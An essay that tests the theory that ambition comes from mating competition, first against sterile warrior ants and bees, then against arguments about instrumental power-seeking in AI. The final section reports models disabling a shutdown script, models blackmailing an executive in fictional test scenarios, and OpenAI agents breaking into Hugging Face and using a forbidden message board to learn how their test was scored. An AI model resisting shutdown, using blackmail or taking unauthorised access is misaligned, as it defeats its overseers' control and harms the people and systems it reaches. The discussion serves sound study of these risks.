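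Powerful men could still have had more sexual partners than other men. Caesar was notorious for his affairs, and Roman masters could force slaves to have sex with them. The drive might also have evolved under polygyny and persisted after the reward had shrunk. Both replies are plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the argument that monogamy makes men less competitive. A supporter of the mating explanation could attribute a fall in ambition under monogamy to the loss of the reward, and could explain the absence of a fall by saying that the drive evolved too long ago to respond to the change. To be testable, the theory has to specify beforehand which ambitions depend on a man's chances of marrying.

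We cannot measure ambition by counting conquests, because a rich and orderly state can conquer more than a poor one even if its leaders are no more ambitious. Henrich and colleagues think monogamy helped make states rich and orderly, so conquest could increase while rivalry between individual men declines.

The soldiers and the commanders may also have had different motives. For about two centuries Rome barred serving soldiers from legal marriage, so its armies contained many of the unmarried young men whom Henrich and colleagues worry about. But the senators and emperors who sent them to war were usually already married. Conquest brought these leaders land, revenue, security against rivals and an inheritance for their children, which would have been worth having even if conquest had never brought them another woman.

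## Warfare and territory among sterile insect workers

Sexual selection explains fighting by worker ants and bees less easily than it explains the ambition of Roman senators or eunuchs. Senators may have kept a taste for conquest that evolved when conquest won men wives, and eunuchs may have inherited their ambition from men who fathered children. In eusocial species a few individuals breed while the rest work, and in many of these species the workers do the fighting. Workers seldom or never mate, so their ways of fighting cannot have spread by winning them mates. Ant and bee workers are also all female, although termites have workers of both sexes.

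### Tournaments and raids among honeypot ants

The honeypot ant *Myrmecocystus mimicus* eats mainly termites and nectar. In *Foraging and Spatiotemporal Territories in the Honey Ant Myrmecocystus mimicus Wheeler*, Hölldobler (1981) reports on four summers of watching these ants near the border of Arizona and New Mexico. When foragers found termites near another colony's nest, some ran home and led 200 or more workers to that nest. These workers kept the residents busy at the entrance while other ants from their colony carried off the termites.

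Hölldobler calls these confrontations tournaments. They often involve hundreds of ants but almost no physical fights. Two rivals walk on stiffened legs, raise their heads and abdomens, drum on each other with their antennae and kick. After a few seconds one gives way, usually the smaller, and the winner moves on to another opponent. Some ants inflate their abdomens, and a few have climbed small stones, which seemed to help them dislodge an opponent. Ants from one tournament had heads about 1.4 mm wide, compared with 1.0 mm for foragers from the same two colonies. Red deer stags also size each other up before they risk a fight, but unlike worker ants, they gain mates by winning.

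Lumsden and Hölldobler (1983), in *Ritualized Combat and Intercolony Communication in Ants*, describe tournaments as temporary borders within which colonies gather food. Some colonies regularly do better than others. Among three neighbouring nests that Hölldobler mapped for three weeks, one often stopped the other two from foraging. He calls this a kind of dominance order, and the strongest colony did use threats to keep its priority in access to food.

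Food alone could start a conflict. Three other colonies had foraged near each other for 12 days without a tournament when Hölldobler put out several hundred termites between two of the nests. The next day he moved the food to about 5 metres from one nest and 15 from the other. Workers from the colony farther from the food went in three columns to the other nest and stopped its ants from foraging. The blockade continued for several days after he stopped supplying termites.

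When one colony is much stronger than the other, the display ends quickly and the stronger colony raids the weaker one. Hölldobler recorded 34 raids, about 8% of the tournaments he saw. The victims were young colonies, and he estimated that the raiders outnumbered them by at least ten to one. The raiders killed the resident queen in three raids and drove her off in two. In eight raids with nearly complete counts, they took 1,155 larvae, 1,295 pupae and 554 honeypot workers, 176 of which were dead. Many of the captured young later worked for the raiders, which is why Hölldobler's *Tournaments and slavery in a desert ant* calls them enslaved. Workers also killed or drove off 49 newly mated queens that tried to dig nests near established colonies. The winners gained food and labour and removed future competitors.

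### Border battles between Argentine ants

Argentine ants fight much deadlier battles, and an ant that steps into a rival colony's territory usually dies. In their native range, their colonies span only hundreds of metres. Elsewhere, with few effective competitors, a colony can keep growing because young queens stay in it and move with workers to new nests. Moffett (2012), in *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*, describes a supercolony that stretches about 1,000 kilometres from San Francisco to the Mexican border. Workers recognise members of their colony by a shared odour, so an ant from one end can join a nest at the other.

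Thomas, Payne-Makris and colleagues (2006, *When supercolonies collide*) studied 16 places where Californian supercolonies met, and visited nine of them every week for six months. Thomas collected the dead from short stretches of the border. From these samples she estimated that fighting around one colony, at Lake Hodges near San Diego, killed at least 15 million workers in six months (Seethaler 2006, *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin*). That is about 80,000 a day, though scaling up from short stretches makes the total uncertain.

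These ants fight over land, which provides food and nest sites. According to *Ant geopolitics*, each colony sometimes gained ground, but the fighting usually ended in stalemate. Defending a border can still be worthwhile if the other colony would otherwise advance. Thomas, Payne-Makris and Suarez (2007), in *Contact between supercolonies elevates aggression in Argentine ants*, found that aggression rose when colonies could interact and fell when the connection between them was cut off.

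The fighting keeps potential mates apart rather than bringing the colonies mates. Thomas and colleagues found little or no gene flow between supercolonies, and Moffett notes that even queens and males seldom, if ever, cross a border and survive.

### Nest takeovers by stingless bees

Two species of Australian stingless bee provide the strictest test because their workers can never reproduce. The University of Sydney's bee laboratory describes workers of *Tetragonula carbonaria* as absolutely sterile. Their ovaries do not function even if they have no queen and unlimited royal jelly, whereas honey bee workers can lay eggs in some circumstances.

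Xia, Keir and colleagues (2025) explain in *Queen turnover, nest usurpation and colony mortality in wild nests* that a colony of *T. carbonaria* or its relative *T. hockingsi* can found a new colony either by stocking an empty site over many months or by seizing another colony's nest, with its stores and brood. After a successful attack, the attacking workers kill the resident queen and install one from their own colony. Lee (2014) reports in *Bees Wage Surprisingly Violent Wars* that only workers, not males, fight.

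Cunningham and colleagues (2014), in *Bees at war*, followed a *T. hockingsi* colony that attacked a *T. carbonaria* hive repeatedly over four months before taking it. Such battles kill thousands of bees on both sides. Among more than 260 hives observed over five years, there were 46 changes of species, probably through takeovers.

Beekeepers might encourage fighting by splitting colonies or placing hives close together, but takeovers also happen in the wild. Xia and colleagues sampled 55 wild nests in a Brisbane forest over five years and inferred from the workers' DNA that *T. hockingsi* had taken over eight *T. carbonaria* nests. They assumed that bees do not move into a nest whose colony has recently died, which is consistent with beekeepers' reports.

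Four of the eight conquering colonies had died by the end of the study, so winning a nest does not guarantee success. At another Brisbane hive, repeated attacks by several colonies killed about 20,000 bees in nine weeks in 2016, and the last occupants died out two weeks later. *A game of hives*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives the usual explanation, that a fully stocked nest is worth the deaths. This is plausible, but to test it, biologists would have to compare how many daughter colonies fighting and non-fighting colonies produce.

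### How selection can favour a worker's death

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how selection can favour an act that kills the animal performing it. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping a relative spreads if *rB* > *C*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two animals (roughly, the extra chance that they share a gene through common descent), *B* is the number of offspring the relative gains, and *C* is the number the helper loses.

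Male ants and bees develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes. Full sisters therefore inherit the same genes from their father, and on average they share half of what they inherit from their mother. This makes their relatedness ½ + ¼ = ¾, as the University of Maryland's *Why worker sterility?* notes, compared with ½ between a mother and her offspring.

Suppose a bee colony can attack a nest to win it for a young queen, who is the workers' sister. The attack would kill 2,000 workers and have a 50% chance of success. If those workers instead lived and stocked an empty site, she would have a 20% chance of getting a nest. A queen with a nest leaves an average of four offspring that breed, so the attack adds (0.50 − 0.20) × 4 = 1.2 breeding offspring, or 0.0006 for each worker that dies. Multiplying by ¾, the workers' relatedness to the queen, gives 0.00045. Selection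 favours the attack because *C*, the number of offspring a worker loses by dying, is zero for a sterile worker. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | *r* | *B* | *rB* | *C* | Does selection favour the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.75 | 0.0006 | 0.00045 | 0 | Yes |
| The workers' mother mated with ten males | 0.30 | 0.0006 | 0.00018 | 0 | Yes |
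| The attack has only a 10% chance of success | 0.75 | −0.0002 | −0.00015 | 0 | No |
| Each worker would otherwise leave 0.0005 breeding sons | 0.75 | 0.0006 | 0.00045 | 0.0005 | No |

When even a sterile worker dies, the colony loses her labour. The third row shows that selection would not favour an attack that used up workers for too small a chance of winning. In the last row, the 2,000 workers would have left only one breeding son between them, but that is enough to stop selection from favouring the fight.

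Argentine ants seem to be an exception to the rule. Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, report that relatedness between nestmates in introduced populations is effectively zero because ants mix freely among nests. If *r* is zero, no benefit to nestmates can offset a cost to a worker's own reproduction, and a sterile worker's genes gain nothing from her sacrifice.

Relatedness depends on which population biologists use for comparison. Two nestmates may be no more genetically alike than any other two members of their supercolony, yet much more alike than two ants on opposite sides of a border. Thomas and colleagues measured genetic difference between groups on a scale where 0 means none, and found 0.08 between sites within a supercolony and 0.29 between supercolonies. A worker that dies defending the border may therefore help ants that are genetically closer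 to her than the ants she fights.

The fighting may also have evolved before people carried the ants abroad. Colonies in Argentina are much smaller and fight more often, so selection had more chance to favour colonies that defended their territory. Argentine ants reached California only about a century before these studies, and their descendants could have kept fighting whether or not it still benefited their colonies.

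### Workers that can breed

Workers in most social insect species can lay at least some eggs. They can produce sons without mating, because unfertilised eggs become males. In the stingless bee *Melipona subnitida*, three workers laid 15 male eggs in two weeks (Koedam and colleagues, 1999, *Clustered male production by workers in the stingless bee*).

Differences in relatedness give workers a reason to compete with their own queen over who lays the male eggs. If the queen mated once, a worker is related by ½ to her own son but only ¼ to a brother. If the queen mated with many males, most of the other workers are the worker's half-sisters, and she is related to their sons by only ⅛. She then does better if the queen lays the male eggs than if other workers do, and honey bee workers do eat each other's eggs.

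In some ants without a separate queen caste, workers fight for the right to breed. Workers of the Brazilian ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* can mate, but normally only the highest-ranking one in a colony does. If another worker challenges her, she may smear the challenger with a secretion, and lower-ranking workers then hold the challenger down. In *Diacamma* ants, the breeder bites off small buds on the backs of young workers, and workers that lose these buds normally never mate. Moffett notes that only a few ant species form dominance hierarchies, and that these hierarchies do not depend on recognising individuals.

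Fights over rank in queenless ants are weaker evidence against the mating explanation than the wars are, because the winner mates and the losers usually do not. The ants are competing for a scarce breeding position, as meerkats do, and males are fairly easy to find. But a supporter of the mating explanation could still reasonably call this sexual selection among females.

### What sterile fighters can and cannot refute

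When stingless bee colonies fight, the workers gain no chance to breed, whichever colony wins. These battles therefore show that competition for resources can evolve without sexual selection on the competitors. They also refute the broad claim that animals seize territory or control only where males compete for mates, but not the narrower premise that male competition for mates produced the human dominance drive.

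These colonies still reproduce sexually. The queen installed after a takeover has to mate, and males often gather near the fighting. A sterile worker doesn't mate, but selection still acts on her genes because they reach the next generation through queens and males. This would support the mating explanation only if the fights won mates for her relatives. A *Tetragonula* queen mates with only one male, and her workers win her a nest rather than mates.

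Ants and bees fight because selection favoured ancestors whose colonies won food, land and nests. Their behaviour is therefore not evidence that a system without an evolutionary history would compete for anything. An AI system without that history would need some other reason to acquire resources, such as a plan for reaching a goal.

Argentine ants identify enemies by smell and can mistake their own colony mates for enemies. In a laboratory experiment that Moffett describes, workers killed colony mates that had been in contact with a particular species of cockroach. Moffett considers such mistakes unimportant in nature, where the colony's odour depends mainly on its genes, but they suggest that a worker can help to hold her colony's border simply by attacking ants that smell wrong. These wars therefore don't show that a worker wants to outrank anyone or understands what the fighting will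 achieve.

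## Power as a means to other goals

Unlike an Argentine ant, a system that can plan might take territory because it works out that doing so would help it achieve its goals, whatever they are. It would not need ancestors that competed for mates or anything else. If this is possible, it casts doubt on the last premise of the argument attributed to Pinker, that nothing else would lead an AI system to seek power.

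### What almost any goal needs

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later developed it. They distinguish final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help it achieve other goals. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental goals are useful across many different final goals and situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

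Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the commonly proposed means to other goals, which include staying in operation, gaining resources and information, and keeping options open. Russell's coffee-fetching robot, for example, has to stay on to finish its errand. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips also has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, since it would make fewer paperclips if they did. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove a famous mathematical conjecture.

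These machines, like the surgeon who wants a second operating theatre, need not want to outrank anyone. Russell made this point in a 2020 debate with Pinker on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Pinker had said that one family of doom scenarios rested on a "will to power". Russell called this a straw man and said he knew of no serious thinker who believed that a will to dominate was the problem.

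Pinker also rejected the idea that an intelligent system must try to survive. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a honey bee dies when it stings because selection has favoured the colony's survival over the bee's. The iPhone is a weak example because it does not choose actions by predicting their results. The bee is a better example and refutes the claim that every goal-directed system protects itself. But under the instrumental argument, a system should protect itself only where survival serves its goal. A willingness to die is also compatible with taking territory, since stingless bee workers die to win nests.

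### Three open outcomes against one

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study mathematically how likely power-seeking is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They treat a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state the world can be in. They define a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different goals. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a dead end is worth 0.5 on average, while a state that offers a lasting choice between two outcomes is worth about 0.67.

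Many goals favour keeping options open. Suppose a cleaning robot can either switch itself off or keep running and later settle in the kitchen, in the hall or on its charger. We don't know what the robot values, so assume that the values of these four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a 1/4 chance of being the best, and three of the four require the robot to keep running, so the probability that it does best by running is 3/4. If running led to nine possible outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 9/10.

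The result does not depend on the draws being independent. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest value falls on one of the three outcomes that require the robot to keep running. Turner and colleagues use this kind of reshuffling to prove that, in many environments, most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, letting a ghost catch the player leads only to a "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

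The proof assumes an agent that always chooses optimally and cares about the distant future, because an agent that valued only its next step would have no reason to consider later outcomes. Trained systems often meet neither condition. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to apply to such systems, but they concede that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complex environments. They also say they do not yet understand when seeking power tends to take power away from others.

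The assumption that goals are random is even more doubtful, because designers choose goals deliberately. If they make shutting down when told the best outcome for 99% of their robots, only 1% have a reason to keep running, whatever the reshuffling argument implies about goals in general. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good goals, but suspect that goals that do not reward harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

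Tarsney treats random goals as representing ignorance, with no outcome favoured in advance and no goal ruled out. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may not predict much. Suppose an agent can use either a laboratory or a warehouse. Without knowing its goals, we can't tell which would give it more power, so the theory does not predict its choice. The prediction would be much easier if the agent could have the laboratory, the warehouse and everything else. Tarsney therefore thinks the theory predicts best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, a chance that few present systems have.

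### Useful is not the same as pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the usual arguments, including Turner's theorem, do not establish the strongest claim, which predictions of catastrophe depend on.

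This is a good objection to treating catastrophe as the default, but it does not support the premise that only mating competition leads to power-seeking. Thorstad remarks that he hopes to be paid every month and that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power. He wants a salary for what it buys. If an AI system acquires computing time or passwords for similar reasons, it is seeking power in the ordinary sense, even if it would stop long before world domination.

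Thorstad has no dominance drive to suppress when he passes a bank. He leaves the money alone because he has other values that count against taking it. A machine without a dominance drive is therefore safe in this respect only if it too has something that counts against taking what is useful, and the disagreement is over whether it would.

### Would an intelligent system pursue one goal at any cost?

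Pinker's best reply is that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would have such values, or would at least understand our instructions well enough not to need them. In his 2019 chapter, he considers an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town to do it. He argues that the story refutes itself, because intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and to understand what a speaker means. Even a car has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine, because its designers wanted more than speed.

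Thorstad offers some evidence for this view. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, an example from Russell's book. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Older illustrations of misplaced goals came from much simpler systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignored the chests they opened, whereas a language model can explain why that would be a mistake.

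Russell answered that the number of goals does not matter. Any list of goals, however long, amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and the danger comes from whatever the list leaves out. Suppose an agent runs a data centre and its score depends on speed, cost and noise, but not on water. If every extra litre of cooling water makes the computers slightly faster without raising cost or noise, the agent's best plan is to use all the water it can get. Its designers can add water to the list, but they cannot add things they do not think of. Russell's example was the colour of the sky, which nobody would list as a goal because nobody expects it to change.

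Russell also objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish. That usage is hard to defend, because Pinker himself separates intelligence from goals. If a system foresees the flood but gives the town no weight, the fault is in its goal rather than its intelligence.

The reply from GPT-4o is better evidence because it suggests that designers no longer have to write every human concern into a formula. But the model was answering a question about a famous thought experiment. Its answer shows that it could recognise the right response. A system may recognise a rule in conversation and still break it during a long task if that helps.

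### Testing, long chains and slow progress

Pinker also argues that developers improve technology in steps, test it before they use it and correct it when it fails. He notes that rates of fatal accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the early twentieth century. He says nobody would give an untested machine control of the world's infrastructure.

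Russell doubted that testing could give enough assurance. He said that Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the circuit, and that testing an agent that acts in the world is far harder. He also recalled LeCun telling him that only someone extremely stupid would give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it globally. When Russell mentioned systems that maximise clicks, LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using clicks years ago, and agreed that this was because clicks were the wrong objective. Facebook had corrected the mistake, as Pinker would expect, but only after deploying the system.

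*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if trainers penalise the power-seeking they notice, they could reward systems for seeking power discreetly, since doing so would still help the systems succeed. In 2020, Russell did not think destruction by AI was particularly likely, partly because he expected early warnings. He thought people had to discuss possible failures to be able to act on those warnings.

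Pinker gave a more general reason for doubt in a 2023 email exchange published by Hanania, a political commentator. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people worried about AI build long chains of dubious assumptions, each of which multiplies our ignorance. Pinker is right that the uncertainty compounds. Thorstad discusses a six-step version of the argument, from building capable agents to the permanent loss of human control. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 26% chance, and at 50% each it has less than a 2% chance. But only the early steps need to be true for a system to take unauthorised access to finish a task, so doubts about the later steps do not make that behaviour unlikely.

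Pinker's argument from slow progress has held up worst. In 2019 he wrote that AI systems were "nowhere near" general intelligence and worked only where no stepwise or abstract reasoning was needed. In June 2022 he debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson published both sides in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker argued that there would be no all-purpose superintelligence, only "better and better gadgets", each built for its own goal. He observed that nobody was using the language model GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs except to show how well it could imitate them.

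A year later, a New York judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The episode counts against both sides, because people were using language models for legal work but the models were still making absurd mistakes. Since then, the same general-purpose models have come to write software, draft correspondence and solve research-level mathematics. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Its estimate rose from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for a model it tested in 2026, and tasks that take a person that long require stepwise reasoning.

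Pinker was more accurate on some other points. He told Aaronson that even geniuses running a thousand times faster would have to wait for experiments, which is still true of much of science. A month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but no single mechanism could provide. He also predicted that self-driving cars would not surpass people for "years if not decades". Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities but are still far from replacing human drivers everywhere. Aaronson replied that much of the disagreement was about timing. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have said that one machine would never play music, order food and do calculations, and would have been right for about a century.

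Rapid progress in AI means Pinker can no longer rely on engineers having decades to learn from their mistakes on weak, specialised systems, though it does not show that AI systems want power or will take it.

### Breeding AI systems

LeCun has argued that AI systems lack a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replies that they are going through it now. Models vary, later versions inherit features from earlier ones, and companies keep the models that succeed, which meets the three conditions biologists usually give for evolution by natural selection. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and armies to favour selfish and deceptive systems.

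Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, summarises an answer he wrote with fellow philosopher Simon Friederich. They accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Most dogs are friendly because breeders do not let aggressive ones reproduce. Selfishness tends to evolve when selection is blind, but people still decide which AI systems to copy and release, and customers do not want a program that turns against them. Similarly, competition between airlines has made flying safer because passengers avoid dangerous ones.

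The comparison with dogs is a good reason not to expect a dominance drive in AI merely because companies compete, but it is a weaker reason not to expect AI to seek power as a means to other goals. Breeders can select only on what they see. A breeder who judged sheepdogs only by the number of sheep in the pen at nightfall might end up with dogs that steal sheep from the neighbours. Similarly, an AI developer mostly sees whether the system completed its task. Training that rewards completed tasks will favour whatever helps to complete them, including extra access when nobody notices how the system got it.

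Boudry concedes to Hendrycks that highly capable AIs might well evolve a lust for dominance if people ever let them compete and reproduce without control, though this wouldn't involve mating either.

### Motives copied from human writing

Pinker and LeCun discuss motives that evolution or engineers put into a system, but a language model can also learn motives from text. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. To predict what a jealous courtier or an ambitious colonel will say next, it has to learn, at least partly, how jealousy and ambition affect what people say. If the model later operates a computer, the text it produces can trigger actions, so in a situation like one where a character in a novel would seize control, it may try to do the same.

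Even if men's ambition evolved through competition for mates, a language model could acquire a version of it from books without sharing that evolutionary history. Later training usually teaches the model to play a helpful assistant, which makes it less likely to act like the ambitious characters in those books but may not remove what it learned about them.

Human writing also contains a great deal of modesty, loyalty and respect for rules. GPT-4o's refusal to experiment on humanity probably comes from training on such writing, so imitation can make a model more restrained as well as more ambitious. Imitation would reproduce women's ambitions along with men's.

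An agent that imitates the human desire for power should act differently from one that wants power as a means to other goals. Suppose researchers offer an agent administrator rights to a computer in a series of trials, and the rights help with its task in only half of them. An agent that wants power as a means should take the rights only when they help or when it thinks they might help later. An agent that takes them every time may be imitating a human desire for control, or it may be repeating a habit it learned in training, regardless of the circumstances. Researchers would need further experiments to tell these two explanations apart.

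### What AI agents have done

By 2025 there was experimental evidence of AI systems resisting shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut them down before they had finished. Some models disabled the script. In other tests that year, the AI company Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional workplaces, where many of them blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them.

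The shutdown tests fit the instrumental argument, since a model that is off cannot finish its problems. But the models had been told to solve the problems, and they may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to that task rather than as an instruction to follow. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the models they examined complied when clearly told that shutdown took priority. In Palisade's tests, however, a few models sometimes resisted even when explicitly told to allow it. The blackmail tests are harder to interpret, because a scenario with a threatened machine and a compromising secret resembles a thriller and strongly suggests what happens next.

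The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a real attack rather than part of a fictional scenario. METR investigated it and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part. It judged that they acted mainly to find out how their test was scored. Knowing this would presumably help an agent score well, so on this reading the agents wanted the information as a means to an end. That motive does not require a wish to outrank OpenAI's staff, Hugging Face or one another.

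The incident has other possible explanations. Training may have rewarded these agents so often for getting round obstacles that they did it out of habit, much as an ant attacks whatever smells wrong. They may also have imitated the hackers in their training data, or copied one another through the messages they exchanged. LeCun blames a badly configured test, which explains how the agents got out better than it explains why so many of them tried. METR's judgement about motive is also less certain than its account of what happened, because an agent's written reasoning may not match what caused its behaviour.

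The claim that power-seeking comes only from competition for mates would still fail if an AI system had learned in training to take access. Training would have favoured this habit because access was useful, much as natural selection favoured a taste for sugar. The explanation most favourable to Pinker is that the system is imitating people, because its behaviour would then trace back to human motives, and perhaps ultimately to mating.

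Around 500 of the agents did not join the attack. Some may have recognised a limit and kept to it, and others may have been busy with something else, but all of them were using a message board they were not supposed to have. Most tasks people give AI agents also end without any known attempt to gain extra access. We would expect this if power is useful only in some tasks and training usually teaches restraint, but also if agents seldom had an opportunity worth taking.
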